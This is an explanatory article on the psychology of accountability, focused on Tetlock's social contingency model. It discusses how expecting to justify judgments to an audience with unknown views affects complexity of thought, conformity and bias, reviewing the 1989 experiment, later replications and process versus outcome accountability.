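# Accountability to an Audience with Unknown Views as a Check on Biased Judgment

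## What accountability is and why the audience might matter

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation that one may have to justify one's judgments or actions to someone else. Researchers have studied its effects in laboratories since the 1970s. Much of their work concerns the claim that people who expect to justify a judgment think differently depending on whether they know the audience's views and whether they have already committed to a position.

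A manager must choose between two candidates, Priya and Tom, for one promotion. On Monday she learns that on Friday she must explain her choice to a director from another office. According to the standard claim, her response will depend on what she knows about the director's view and whether she has already announced a decision, even if the candidates' files and the duty to explain stay the same. If she doesn't know the director's view, she will look for flaws in her own preference. If she knows the director has been telling people for weeks that Tom is ready, she will drift toward Tom. If she announced last week that Priya had the job and the director now wants to hear why, she will spend the week collecting reasons why Priya was the right choice.

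### Expecting to explain, as opposed to being watched or paid

The definition psychologists quote most often comes from a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind most of the theory here. It describes accountability as an expectation that may be "implicit or explicit" (quoted in Sluga's dissertation on decisions under accountability, *Hour of Judgment*), so it doesn't require a scheduled meeting. *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015) lists what the expectation contains: an audience that matters to the person, a reward or penalty that depends on the audience's evaluation, and a belief that the person may have to give an explanation. The evaluation never has to happen, because accountability in this sense is a state of mind. Whether an audience's views are "unknown" also depends on what the person believes. If a manager thinks she can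 guess what the director wants, the director's views count as known, even if she has guessed wrong.

Some definitions of accountability don't require people to explain themselves. Sluga cites one in which accountability means only that people are rewarded when good things happen and punished when bad things happen, which would make a sales commission a form of accountability. The claim about audiences depends on the narrower sense, which includes explanation, because it concerns what people do when they have to prepare reasons.

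Several conditions resemble accountability but have different effects. One is being observed. To convince people that a conversation will take place, experimenters usually tell them it will be taped, and a tape recorder alone might make anyone more self-conscious. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) respond that the taping was the same for every accountable group in their experiment, while people's thinking varied with the audience's views and with whether they thought before or after taking a stand. Self-consciousness may well contribute something, but it can't explain differences between groups that all expected to be taped.

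Expecting to justify a view also affects judgment differently from expecting only to communicate it. In an older line of research, people who expected to pass their impressions on to a listener who knew nothing about the matter became more prone to read someone's behavior as a sign of character and overlook the pressure the person was under, whereas people who expected to justify their impressions became less prone to do so. Tetlock and colleagues draw a similar contrast between accountability, which made people less overconfident, and being told that a judgment matters, which had made them more so.

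Economists often pay experimental subjects for good decisions. In *Separating Real Incentives and Accountability*, Vieider (2008) points out that such experiments often confound payment with the feeling of having to answer to somebody. When he separated the two, accountability made people less likely to reverse a preference when the same options were worded differently, while payment had no effect. The prospect of having to explain a decision may therefore help in a way that a financial reason to get it right does not.

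### People as politicians

Tetlock set out the theory in a 1985 chapter. Research on judgment at the time mostly studied people as lone information processors in a laboratory, and he proposed also viewing them as politicians. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of the chapter, the theory's basic assumptions are that having to answer for one's conduct is a universal problem of social life and that people generally want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to. The manager's constituents are the director, her own team and perhaps the candidate she turns down.

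The social contingency model grew out of this picture. Tetlock and colleagues added an assumption from the psychology of the day, that people are "cognitive misers" who prefer quick, low-effort ways of making up their minds. Nearly everything in the model follows from asking which route to approval takes the least effort in a given situation.

Suppose first that the manager knows the director favors Tom and that she hasn't committed herself to a view. The easiest thing for her to do is agree. Tetlock called this shortcut the acceptability heuristic. It produces a strategic attitude shift, in which her stated view moves toward that of the expected audience. Tetlock told Beck in an interview for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* that people sometimes shift quite deliberately but sometimes, despite the word "strategic", without noticing, and that some snap back to their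 earlier view once the audience has gone.

How the shift happens is less settled than the name "heuristic" implies. If agreeing is close to automatic, people should shift whether or not they have time to think first. But they might also shift because they prepare for the conversation by imagining the other person's view, which brings considerations on that side to mind more easily. They should then shift more when they have sorted out their thoughts before taking a stand. Tetlock and colleagues stated both versions before running their experiment, so this is one of the points where an error in the model would be informative.

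If the manager doesn't know what the director thinks, she can't take the shortcut of agreeing. She still doesn't want to look foolish on Friday, so she has to work out what a reasonable critic might say from either direction and have an answer ready. This is preemptive self-criticism. According to the model, her private thoughts should contain more conflicting considerations, and more attempts to relate them, than if she had no audience or knew her audience's views.

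Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that she still has another lazy option, which is to take a middle position. Saying that both candidates are strong and that the choice was very close would minimize disagreement with almost any director and take hardly any thought. A moderate answer is therefore poor evidence of self-criticism, and a researcher has to look at the reasoning behind it. People can also combine strategies by guessing the audience's position, moving slightly toward it, and preparing for objections in case the guess is wrong.

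The idea has also been applied, in theory, to institutions. In his 1985 chapter, Tetlock singled out "multiple advocacy", Alexander George's proposal for structured debate among advocates from different parts of an organization. According to Psych Safety's summary, one of its crucial ingredients is that nobody knows what the top leadership thinks. If a leader opens the meeting with an opinion, everyone else can adopt it instead of thinking the question through.

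Prior commitment makes both strategies less attractive. Once the manager has announced Priya, agreeing with a director who prefers Tom means publicly reversing herself, and people don't like to seem unwilling to stand by their convictions. Dwelling on the weak points of her choice would supply the case against her. So she puts most of her effort into defensive bolstering, which means thinking of reasons why her position is right. The model predicts that the thoughts people report after committing themselves will be simpler and more one-sided than those they report beforehand, even when nobody will ask about them, because people like to feel consistent in their own eyes. It also predicts a larger effect when people are accountable, because they then also want to look consistent to others.

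Tetlock built the model to reconcile seemingly contradictory findings, in which accountability led sometimes to conformity, sometimes to more careful thought and sometimes to stubbornness. Its fit with those findings is therefore weak evidence for it. The evidence that matters comes from experiments designed afterwards, such as the one in 1989.

None of the three strategies is admirable or shameful in itself. Tetlock made this point to Beck with examples from politics. Moving toward the audience can look like cowardice or responsiveness to the people, bolstering can look like rigidity or principle, and self-criticism can look like statesmanship or flip-flopping. A preference for self-criticism therefore has to be based on its effect on judgment.

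### When the person finds out

The manager might learn about Friday's meeting before she opens the candidates' files, after she reads them but before she chooses, or after she announces a name. Accountability is pre-decisional if she learns of it before she settles on a judgment, and post-decisional if she learns of it after she has committed to a choice.

It also matters whether she learns about the meeting before or after she reads the files, because people form impressions as they read. If she knows beforehand, the prospect of questions can affect which parts of a file she reads closely and which she dismisses. If she learns afterwards, she can reconsider only what she happened to notice and remember. Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, showed subjects how real people had answered 16 items of a personality test and asked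 them to predict the answers to 16 more. Subjects who learned before seeing the first 16 answers that they would have to justify their predictions were more accurate, and had more appropriate confidence, than those who learned afterwards. The benefit therefore appeared when people knew they would be accountable before they saw the evidence, not merely before they decided.

Bolstering depends more on whether people have committed to a position than on when they learn they will be held accountable. A manager who knew about the director from the start may still begin defending Priya as soon as she puts Priya's name in writing. Early notice gives her a chance to think openly, but she can lose it by taking a position too soon.

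### Judging the method or the result

The director could ask the manager how she compared the two candidates, which is process accountability, or wait a year and see how the new team leader has done, which is outcome accountability. Most workplaces use some blend of the two. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) gives the case for each. Defenders of process accountability argue that judging people on things they don't control is unfair and inefficient, since it rewards and punishes them for luck. Defenders of outcome accountability reply that people who answer only for their methods will follow the accepted ritual and then excuse a bad result by saying they followed procedure.

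Laboratory experiments have tended to favor process accountability, but Patil and colleagues point out that most of them did not tell participants which procedures the evaluator considered good. Organizations often do. A manager given a personnel form with five headings may know nothing about which candidate the director prefers and still know exactly what an acceptable justification looks like. She can then use the acceptability heuristic to choose her method. An audience whose preferred candidate is unknown can therefore still have predictable views about procedure. The benefits of process accountability in the laboratory may owe a good deal to participants not knowing which procedures the evaluator favored, and they need not carry over to a workplace with a checklist.

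### Scoring the structure of an argument

To test any of this, researchers need a measure of how people think that doesn't depend on which side they take. They usually use integrative complexity, a score from 1 to 7 that trained coders give to a piece of text based on its differentiation and integration. Differentiation is the number of distinct considerations the writer recognizes. Several points that favor the same conclusion for the same sort of reason add little to it. Integration is the extent to which the writer connects distinct considerations, so it requires differentiation.

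Three invented answers from the manager show how the scale works:

- Score 1: "Priya should get it. She sells more than anyone else in the office, and selling is what we're here for. I honestly don't see what there is to discuss."
- Score 3: "Priya sells more than anyone else. On the other hand she has never run a team, and Tom has covered for me twice without any trouble."
- Score 5: "How much Priya's inexperience matters depends on what the job turns into. If we take on trainees this year, the team leader will mostly be coaching, and Tom is better at that. If we don't, the job is mostly selling. I'd choose Priya, but only if the trainees go to the other office."

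The first answer gives one consideration and expresses no doubts. In the second, the manager gives two considerations that favor different conclusions but doesn't relate them to each other. In the third, she explains when each should carry more weight and bases her conclusion on that. A score of 7 would require a more elaborate account of how several trade-offs affect one another, and no answer in the 1989 experiment scored that high. Even scores mark transitions between levels.

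Coders score only the structure of an answer. As Tetlock and colleagues stress, people can defend almost any position in a simple or complex way. The score also doesn't measure whether the facts are true or the decision is fair. If Priya is the better candidate by a wide margin, the answer that scores 1 reaches the right conclusion, and the extra considerations in the other two are mostly irrelevant. Or the manager might be Tom's old friend and write a subtle paragraph about trainees because it leads to Tom, and that paragraph would still score 5.

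### Why this might make people fairer

The idea that people behave better when they have to answer for themselves is old. Hall and colleagues attribute to Plato the view that without accountability we would all behave unjustly, and they open with Adam Smith's remark that an accountable being "must give an account of its actions to some other". Smith added that such a being must regulate its actions "according to the good-liking of this other". That description fits the manager drifting toward Tom as well as it fits someone behaving justly. Whether accountability makes people fairer therefore seems to depend a lot on who the audience is.

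An audience with unknown views looks promising here. A person who wants to promote a friend, or to excuse in herself what she would condemn in a colleague, can generally find one respectable reason for doing so and stop looking. An unknown audience gives her a motive to continue, because the listener might sympathize with the person who loses out. Tetlock described the effect to Beck as becoming "less egocentric" and trying to anticipate the grounds on which reasonable people might object. If so, such an audience should work against partiality in particular, since partiality consists largely in giving too little weight to how things look to other people.

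It could fail in at least three ways. The manager can only anticipate objections that occur to her. If everyone she can imagine facing on Friday shares a prejudice, such as one against older candidates, not knowing the director's views won't lead her to anticipate an objection to it. She may also give weak objections too much weight, so that a clear case starts to look close. And she is preparing a judgment she can defend, which will often but not always be the correct one, so she could answer every question the director asks and still be unjust to Tom.

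## The experiment that varied both the audience and the moment of commitment

In his 1983 paper *Accountability and Complexity of Thought*, Tetlock asked students for their positions on three current social issues. Most of them expected to justify their answers afterwards, face to face, to another student. He told one group that this partner was consistently liberal, another that the partner was consistently conservative, and a third nothing about the partner's views. A control group expected no discussion. Kunka (1985) describes the procedure in detail in *Sociopolitical Orientation and Self-Presentation in the Measurement of Moral Judgement* because he borrowed most of it. Before answering the questionnaire, students wrote down their thoughts on each issue, and Tetlock assured them that the partner would see only the questionnaire. The answers therefore show what students were prepared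 to tell the partner, while the notes give some idea of how they had been thinking.

Students who expected a liberal partner gave more liberal answers than the control group, and students who expected a conservative gave more conservative ones, but neither group wrote more complex notes. The students who knew nothing about their partner wrote more complex notes than everyone else, and their answers were only very slightly more liberal than the control group's. That difference could easily have been chance, but Tetlock suspected that these students had guessed the likely politics of a fellow student.

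Everyone in the 1983 study wrote notes before answering, so it couldn't show how people think after they have taken a stand. Tetlock and colleagues added that comparison in a 1989 experiment that tested all three predictions of the social contingency model.

### The set-up

The researchers randomly assigned 325 participants to eight conditions of about 40 people each. The issues were affirmative action quotas, capital punishment, a freeze on making and deploying nuclear weapons, and whether the University of California should charge tuition. The university didn't charge tuition at the time, and the experimenter explained that doing so would substantially increase what students paid. The researchers counted opposition to tuition as the liberal position, which was also the position that would save students money.

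The experimenter told participants without an audience that nobody could trace their answers to them. These participants marked their pages with a five-digit number they chose, and the experimenter said that researchers at another institution would analyze the data. Accountable participants heard the same promise about their written thoughts, but they also expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation, and that partner would see their policy ratings. In the unknown condition, they heard nothing more about the partner. In the liberal and conservative conditions, the experimenter said the partner had shown consistently liberal or conservative views in an earlier testing session, and gave the partner's position on all four issues.

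Half of the participants in each audience condition then had five minutes to list their thoughts and feelings about each issue before rating the policies on 7-point scales (unfair to fair, foolish to wise, bad to good). The other half rated the policies first and then listed their thoughts.

Two coders scored the thoughts for integrative complexity. One did not know the hypotheses or which condition each text came from, and the researchers used that coder's score when the two disagreed. The coders' expectations are therefore unlikely to have produced the results.

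### Complexity before and after taking a stand

These are the average complexity scores, on the scale from 1 to 7:

| Audience | Thoughts written first | Attitudes stated first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Among people who wrote their thoughts first, those with an unknown audience scored about half a point higher than those with no audience, a gap that chance would produce less than once in a thousand tries. They also scored higher than people who expected a liberal or a conservative. The effect was statistically reliable on three of the four issues. On tuition it went in the same direction but was too small to be sure of. (Tuition was also the issue on which students had money at stake, though with only four issues that may be a coincidence.)

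People who knew the partner's politics scored slightly higher on complexity of thinking than people with no partner, but the difference wasn't reliable. A known audience didn't make people's thinking worse on this measure, but it didn't bring the improvement that an unknown audience did.

Among people who stated their attitudes first, accountability lowered complexity. Those with a partner whose views were unknown scored 0.25 below those with no partner, and those with a liberal partner scored 0.32 below. The evidence for the 0.17 drop with a conservative partner is weaker. Tetlock and colleagues report that it just reached the usual threshold (p = .05), but their test statistic gives that p-value only on a one-sided test. The more common two-sided test would give about .10.

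The biggest difference is in the row for unknown views. These participants all had the same information about the same sort of partner, but changing only the order of two pieces of paperwork moved their thinking from the most complex in the experiment to nearly the least complex.

Commitment without an audience had no such effect, although the model had predicted a smaller one. Unaccountable participants scored 1.64 after committing themselves and 1.56 before, a negligible difference that was, if anything, opposite to the predicted direction.

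Unaccountable people who had already rated the policies did, however, list more liberal thoughts per issue than those who wrote first, an average of 2.26 compared with 1.75. The two groups listed about the same number of conservative thoughts. Because the sample was mostly liberal, this looks like some private bolstering, but the researchers didn't test this comparison separately.

The commitment was also very weak. Unaccountable participants had made anonymous marks on a scale, while accountable participants signed their names and expected questions about their ratings. Someone who has announced a promotion to the whole office is much more committed than either group, and might well start bolstering even if nobody asks for her reasons.

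All of these averages are low. If, for simplicity, every answer scored either 1 (a single consideration) or 3 (at least two, left unconnected), an average of 1.56 would mean that 28% of answers mentioned a second consideration, and an average of 2.05 would mean that a little over half did. That's a worthwhile change, but it mostly consists of more people raising one. The averages give little reason to think that an unknown audience got many people to work out how competing considerations relate to each other.

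### When participants learned about the conversation

Every accountable participant, in both orders, learned about the conversation and the partner before rating any policies. The two orders differed only in whether participants recorded their thoughts before or after the ratings. The right-hand column of the table therefore doesn't show the effect of announcing accountability after a decision, which the experiment didn't test. The manager in the example knows all along that she must explain her choice on Friday, and the researchers read notes she made either before or after announcing that she chose Priya.

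The results therefore suggest that early notice doesn't keep people open-minded once they have committed themselves. They don't show what happens when people learn only afterwards that they must give reasons. A person in that position might be less open-minded, since she took her stand without preparing for questions, or she might find it easier to back down from a choice she made casually. In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, Tetlock and Kim told people they were accountable either before or after they saw the evidence, but always before they made a judgment. Experiments on people who keep funding a failing decision come closer to testing a demand for reasons that follows commitment.

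The low scores after commitment also don't show that people reached their positions thoughtlessly. A participant could have weighed both sides while looking at the rating scales, settled on a position, and then written down only the arguments she expected to need. Thoughts written after commitment show how people prepare to defend a view, and may show little about how they formed it.

### Conformity took some thought

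The attitude ratings contained the result that the researchers had least expected. Higher numbers are more liberal, and 4 is the midpoint:

| Audience | Thoughts written first | Attitudes stated first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Unknown views | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 4.67 |

People who wrote their thoughts first shifted their answers toward the partner's views, by about 0.7 points when the partner was liberal and 0.4 when the partner was conservative. Even with a conservative partner, the average stayed on the liberal side of the midpoint, so people who conformed more often softened their views than abandoned them. When the partner's views were unknown, answers stayed close to those of the unaccountable group. If everyone in this mostly liberal group had given a middling answer to avoid effort, their average should have moved noticeably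 toward the midpoint of 4. Their complex notes are therefore more likely to reflect real effort, though shifts in opposite directions could have canceled out in the average.

Among people who rated the policies first, the partner's views made no reliable difference. They knew just as much about the partner, so agreement doesn't seem to have been automatic. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that those who did shift had done so by considering the policies from the partner's perspective. The notes offer some support for this, since people expecting a liberal listed more liberal thoughts and fewer conservative ones than the unaccountable group did, and people expecting a conservative did the reverse. When the researchers adjusted statistically for the numbers of liberal and conservative thoughts, the shifts in attitude shrank, and the difference between the two orders was no longer reliable.

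Some of the shift remained after this adjustment, though, so some people may have changed their ratings without changing their thoughts. The 1983 results suggest the same, since students' answers had moved toward the partner's views considerably more than their private notes had. The adjustment also can't show whether people's thoughts changed before they decided to go along with the partner. Someone might have decided first and then listed thoughts to match. A simpler explanation is that the writing task gave people several more minutes to remember who they were going to meet.

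On any of these readings, conformity took time. In this experiment, among people who had to answer to an audience with known views, only those who first stopped to write down their thoughts conformed, though one might expect this step to help them resist the audience's influence.

### A known opponent did well on one measure

The researchers also measured how one-sided the thoughts were. For each issue, they counted the liberal thoughts and the conservative thoughts, then divided the larger count by the total number of thoughts, including neutral ones. Lower scores mean more balance. For example, three liberal thoughts and one conservative thought would score 0.75, while four liberal thoughts would score 1.

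Among people who wrote first, the score was about the same with an audience whose views were unknown (0.75) as with one known to be conservative (0.74). It was 0.82 both with a liberal audience and with no audience.

The likely reason is that most participants were liberal. They listed 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones, and often used the conservative thoughts to qualify an otherwise liberal argument. For most of them, a conservative partner was a known opponent, so preparing to meet one meant thinking of conservative arguments. Part of the benefit of an unknown audience may therefore come from the prospect of disagreement, which a known critic can also provide.

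There are two reasons not to overstate this. The unknown audience still produced more complex thoughts than the conservative one (2.05 against 1.76). And among people expecting a conservative, those who took liberal positions wrote no more complex thoughts than those who took conservative positions, even though the liberals were the ones who expected disagreement. Among people expecting a liberal, those who expected to disagree did write more complex thoughts. Tetlock and colleagues attribute this difference to the liberal mood among the students. If they are right, a known opponent prompts self-criticism mainly in people who already feel outnumbered, and an opponent from a local minority may have little effect.

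The balance scores also slightly weaken the evidence for bolstering, because on this measure accountability added less to the effect of commitment than the complexity scores suggest. The thoughts of people who had already stated their attitudes were more one-sided in every condition, with averages from 0.86 to 0.92, but only those expecting a liberal audience were reliably more one-sided than people with no audience.

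### How unknown was the unknown partner?

Participants knew that the partner was another participant, and because the student population was liberal, they could have made a decent guess about that person's politics. Tetlock had suspected as much in 1983. If they did guess, the "unknown" condition was a liberal-audience condition in which participants were less sure of the partner's views.

The 1989 results are fairly good evidence that participants didn't confidently assume a liberal partner. If they had, they should have responded like the people who knew their partner was liberal. Instead, among those who wrote first, the unknown group scored higher on complexity (2.05 against 1.66) and gave much less liberal ratings (4.68 against 5.49). Some doubt about the partner's views therefore seems to have been enough to change behavior, even if participants could guess them. It is less clear how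 much doubt people need. A new employee presenting to a director she has never met may be as uncertain as these students were, but someone who has worked for the same director for ten years usually isn't.

None of the four issues has a correct answer, so the experiment can't show that complex thinkers judged better. Most people would also grant that both sides have some merit on questions like capital punishment and affirmative action.

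The researchers also looked for differences between kinds of people and found few. Dogmatic participants wrote somewhat simpler thoughts overall, but they responded to the audiences much as others did. Socially anxious participants reportedly thought in more complex ways before committing themselves to an unknown audience and in simpler ways after committing themselves to a conservative one. That would fit the model, since socially anxious people should care most about approval. But the two printed correlations have the same sign, so at least one of them contradicts the description. They were also among many exploratory tests, so they are weak evidence.

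### Attempts to repeat the experiments

There seems to be no published direct replication of either the 1983 or the 1989 experiment. The part of the 1989 experiment in which people wrote their thoughts first closely repeated the 1983 study and gave the same main result, but Tetlock ran both. The evidence for the reversal after commitment comes only from the 1989 experiment.

Kunka ran a near-replication in 1985 with 135 undergraduates at a Jesuit university in Chicago. The students wrote private thoughts about three moral dilemmas (euthanasia, an escaped prisoner and a student takeover of a university building), then gave answers that some of them expected to justify to a liberal or conservative instructor. An audience with known views did not significantly affect complexity, which agrees with Tetlock. Unfortunately, Kunka left out the unknown audience because he expected its results to be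 too ambiguous to be very useful.

Unlike Tetlock, Kunka measured his students' politics beforehand. Both liberals and conservatives moved toward the middle, whether they expected a liberal or a conservative instructor. On a conservatism scale from 0 to 28, liberals averaged 8.5 with no audience, 12.1 with a conservative instructor and 11.1 with a liberal one. Since liberals became less liberal even for a liberal, they seem to have been hedging rather than conforming. But this evidence is suggestive at best, because only the shift among conservatives expecting a liberal was statistically reliable on its own, and some students told Kunka afterwards that they had doubted the discussion would happen.

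Without knowing where people started, we can't tell from the 1989 attitude ratings whether the liberal audience drew everyone toward its views or only moved the conservative minority toward the center. The size of the shift counts against the second explanation. If a third of the participants were conservative and only they moved, they would have had to move an average of about two points on a 7-point scale to raise the overall average by 0.7. Probably at least some liberals also became more liberal for the liberal partner.

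Kunka's students averaged between 2.0 and 2.2 on complexity with no audience, about the same as the highest-scoring group in Tetlock's 1989 study. The topics and coders were different, so the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable, but a change of subject matter may affect complexity as much as an unknown audience does.

The most direct challenge is an undergraduate thesis, Ploger's *The Effect of Accountability on Dialectical and Elaborative Complexity* (2018). Ploger randomly assigned 185 students to write about abortion, immigration, climate change and gun ownership, either with complete anonymity or expecting to explain their views to someone whose opinions they didn't know. Ploger found no evidence that accountability raised integrative complexity (p = .324).

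A small sample is unlikely to explain this. Calculated from the 1989 statistics, the gap between an unknown audience and no audience was nearly 0.9 standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind. A study with 185 people would almost certainly detect a gap that size and would probably detect one half as large. The 1989 figure is therefore probably an overestimate, at least for students writing about today's controversies.

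But Ploger also found that accountable students were more likely to drop out (p = .007), which makes the null result harder to interpret. Uneven dropout means the groups are no longer comparable, and those who left may have been the ones who worried most about facing a critic. The accountable participants in 1989 had reported more nervousness and embarrassment than the unaccountable ones, although they also said they were having more fun. *Coping with accountability cross-pressures* (Green et al., 2000) treats leaving the situation as one way of coping with accountability, along with procrastinating and passing the decision to somebody else. Ploger's dropouts suggest that some people who can't agree with the audience will leave, if they can, instead of thinking harder.

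## Experiments in which expecting to justify a judgment reduced error

From 1983 on, Tetlock and other psychologists used tasks in which errors could be identified, unlike questions about capital punishment or abortion. In some, the researchers knew the truth, such as what a real person had answered on a questionnaire. In others, they changed something that should make no difference, such as the order of the same evidence, and counted any resulting change in people's answers as an error. This second standard is weaker, because someone who is unaffected by the order of the evidence can still convict an innocent person.

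### The order of evidence in a murder case

People who read a long file tend to form an impression early and fit later facts into it, which psychologists call a primacy effect. If the manager reads Priya's sales figures first, she may attribute a later complaint about Priya to a grudge, but if she reads the complaint first, she may attribute the sales to luck.

In *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions*, another paper from 1983, Tetlock gave people the evidence in a murder case and asked them to judge the defendant's guilt. Some read the incriminating evidence first and others the exonerating evidence. Some never expected to justify their judgment, some learned before reading that they would have to, and some learned this only after reading. People who never expected to justify their judgment, and those who learned only after reading, thought the defendant more likely to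 be guilty if they had read the incriminating evidence first. Among people who knew before reading, the order made no reliable difference.

Later summaries disagree about how much accountability reduced the primacy effect. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect*, write that accountability eliminated the effect and improved people's memory of the evidence, while Sluga writes only that it reduced the effect. Both could be right, since an effect can be too small for an experiment to detect without being zero. Sluga quotes Tetlock's conclusion that accountability might be a "simple, but surprisingly effective, social check" on many errors of judgment.

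### Reading beliefs into an assigned essay

If a teacher tells a student to write an essay in favor of affirmative action, the essay is poor evidence of what the student believes, but readers still tend to conclude that he supports the policy. Psychologists call this overattribution, or the fundamental attribution error, because readers attribute to the person what the situation can explain.

Tetlock tested this in *A Social Check on the Fundamental Attribution Error* (1985). People read an essay for or against affirmative action, learned whether the writer had chosen the position or been assigned it, and estimated the writer's real attitude. As in the murder case, some people did not expect to justify their impressions, some learned before reading that they would have to, and some learned only afterwards. Both groups who read the essay without expecting to justify their impressions made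 the usual error of giving too little weight to the assignment. Those who knew beforehand were significantly more sensitive to whether the position had been assigned.

The best-known explanation of the error, according to Corneille and colleagues (1999), is that people start from what the essay seems to show and then adjust too little for the circumstances. If accountability helped only by making people adjust further, it should also have helped those who learned about it after reading the essay but before answering. It didn't, which suggests that people who knew beforehand read the essay differently, perhaps by keeping the assignment in mind.

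Corneille and colleagues were interested in whether people feel they are in a position to judge at all. A reader who expects questions may notice that she knows almost nothing about the writer and give a noncommittal answer, without having read the essay any more carefully.

### Why it matters that late notice didn't help

A noncommittal answer would look like an improvement in both experiments. A person who rates every defendant as equally likely to be guilty or innocent shows no primacy effect, and one who rates every essay writer as neutral makes no overattribution error. Tetlock and Boettger state the general problem that accountability may change what people are willing to say without changing how they think.

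The groups who learned only after reading that they would have to defend their answers help to separate these possibilities. They knew this when they answered, so if expecting questions had merely made people cautious, they should have been cautious too. Their answers instead resembled those of people who expected no questions, so the improvement among the people told before reading probably began while they read. The better memory for the evidence in the murder case fits this explanation.

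Late notice may also have failed because people who have read a whole file have usually formed an opinion, even if they haven't told anyone. A sudden demand for reasons might then lead them to defend it, as in the 1989 experiment, where people who had already rated the policies wrote more one-sided thoughts. If so, early notice might help mainly by reaching people before they have a view to defend, which would change how they think without necessarily making them take in the evidence more carefully. People who learned late also had less time to prepare for questions.

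### Accuracy and confidence in predicting strangers' answers

Tetlock and Kim's personality-prediction experiment used a stronger standard, because they could compare each prediction with the test taker's actual answer. There too, the benefits to accuracy and confidence depended on telling participants early that they would have to justify their predictions.

Participants were also less overconfident. Someone who says she is 80% sure of each of a hundred predictions and gets 65 right is overconfident by 15 points. She can correct this by learning more about the people she is judging, or just by saying 65%. The reduction in overconfidence is therefore weaker evidence of better thinking than the increase in accuracy.

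Tetlock and Boettger report that greater complexity of thought statistically accounted for the improvements in both, probably because people who expected questions paid more attention to answers that didn't fit their picture of the test taker. For example, a reader who notices that a test taker says she loves parties but dreads meeting strangers will predict her other answers more carefully. But Tetlock and Kim measured complexity without manipulating it separately, so something else, such as general effort, could have raised both complexity and accuracy.

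The effect on accuracy also doesn't appear in every prediction task. In an experiment reported in Ruscio's *The Role of Complex Thought in Clinical Prediction* (2000), 112 people made the kind of predictions that clinicians make about patients. Accountability improved their confidence under some conditions but was unrelated to their accuracy. Accuracy was related to need for cognition, which is how much a person generally enjoys effortful thinking. Ruscio recommends restructuring the task and selecting and training the forecasters.

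Tetlock and Boettger give a reason to expect mixed results. The experiments in which accountability reduced bias all used tasks where noticing more considerations was likely to help. When much of what they are given is irrelevant, accountable people use the irrelevant information too, and their predictions get worse.

### Stereotypes, first impressions and steady judgment

Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Lay-Inferences*, studied why people stop looking for alternatives once they have an answer. Their experiments covered first impressions, ethnic stereotypes and anchoring, which is the tendency to stay too close to a starting number. In the stereotype experiment, people graded an essay after seeing a name for its writer that suggested a particular ethnic background. All three biases were weaker when people expected others to evaluate their judgments, and stronger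 when they had to hurry. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, summarize the benefit of accountability as making people take evidence against their hypotheses more seriously.

Time pressure limits this benefit in practice. A manager with ten minutes for each file may expect hard questions later and still have no time to look for what she missed.

In Hagafors and Brehmer's 1983 paper, *Does Having to Justify One's Judgments Change the Nature of the Judgment Process?*, participants judged cases from several cues, much as a manager might rate candidates from sales, experience and references. Having to justify their judgments could make people more consistent, so that they gave similar answers to similar cases. Tetlock and Mellers describe the effect more generously, saying that accountability made people more self-aware and more accurate in judging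 how things vary together.

Consistency and accuracy are different, though they are related. Researchers who study such tasks often break accuracy down in a formula called the lens model, which in its simplest form is:

accuracy = knowledge × predictability × consistency

Accuracy here is the correlation between a person's judgments and the true values. Knowledge is how well the person's rule matches the best rule for combining the cues, predictability is how closely the true values follow the cues, and consistency is how closely the person sticks to her rule. If knowledge is 0.9 and predictability is 0.8, raising consistency from 0.7 to 0.9 raises accuracy from about 0.50 to 0.65. If knowledge is zero, accuracy stays at zero however consistently she applies her rule. If her rule favors candidates who remind her of herself, applying it more consistently makes her more unfair.

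### What people could guess about these audiences

In Tetlock's three experiments, people had to justify their judgments to an audience whose opinion the experimenter did not state. How much they could still guess about that opinion depends on the task.

In the murder case, a participant might have guessed that the researcher leaned toward conviction. But a small shift in that direction would have raised guilt ratings for both orders of evidence and left the gap between them intact. The gap would have closed only if nearly everyone had copied the same guess, so the audience's view was effectively unknown. In the essay experiment, people could probably guess what a university researcher thought about affirmative action, but that would have told them little about what the writer thought. They could more easily have guessed that a psychologist who mentions an assignment wants them to take it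 into account. If some did, they were conforming to a known audience, which happened to improve their answers.

A more important difference is that the researchers in the personality experiment had the test takers' real answers, so participants had to be right to agree with them. The same is true whenever the experimenter knows the rule that connects the cues to the truth, as in most tasks like Hagafors and Brehmer's. Participants didn't know what the audience would say, but they had good reason to think a better judgment would please it. The manager can't assume that about the director, who may simply prefer Tom. Kruglanski and Freund's graders had no such answer key to match, so it matters whether they thought their audience shared the stereotype. If they believed it disapproved of ethnic bias, they could easily guess its views even though it hadn't stated them.

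These studies compared people who had an audience with people who had none, but no study included an audience known to favor a particular answer. They are evidence that expecting questions can reduce error when nobody has announced an opinion. They didn't test whether announcing one would have removed the benefit, which can only be inferred from the experiments on political attitudes.

### Why judging the method might help

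*Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, 1996) compared process accountability with outcome accountability. People estimated probabilities about other people's attitudes. Those who expected to explain how they made their judgments did better than those judged on results. Sluga describes the benefit as greater accuracy, and Patil and colleagues more narrowly as better calibration, meaning that the stated probabilities matched more closely how often the person was right.

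Siegel-Jacobs and Yates suggested that people judged on results feel less control, and that the stress this causes hurts their performance. They also compared judging people on results to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, because it gives people a goal but no method for reaching it.

Sluga doubts both explanations. The only comparison he knows of that measured stress found similar levels under the two kinds of accountability. Most experimenters who hold people accountable for process say very little about what a good process is, so they provide little extra guidance. He finds more support for the idea that having to explain a method makes people think more deliberately, though this evidence is also mixed. One eye-tracking study found that people searched for more information under process accountability, but Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found no difference in how much information people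 acquired.

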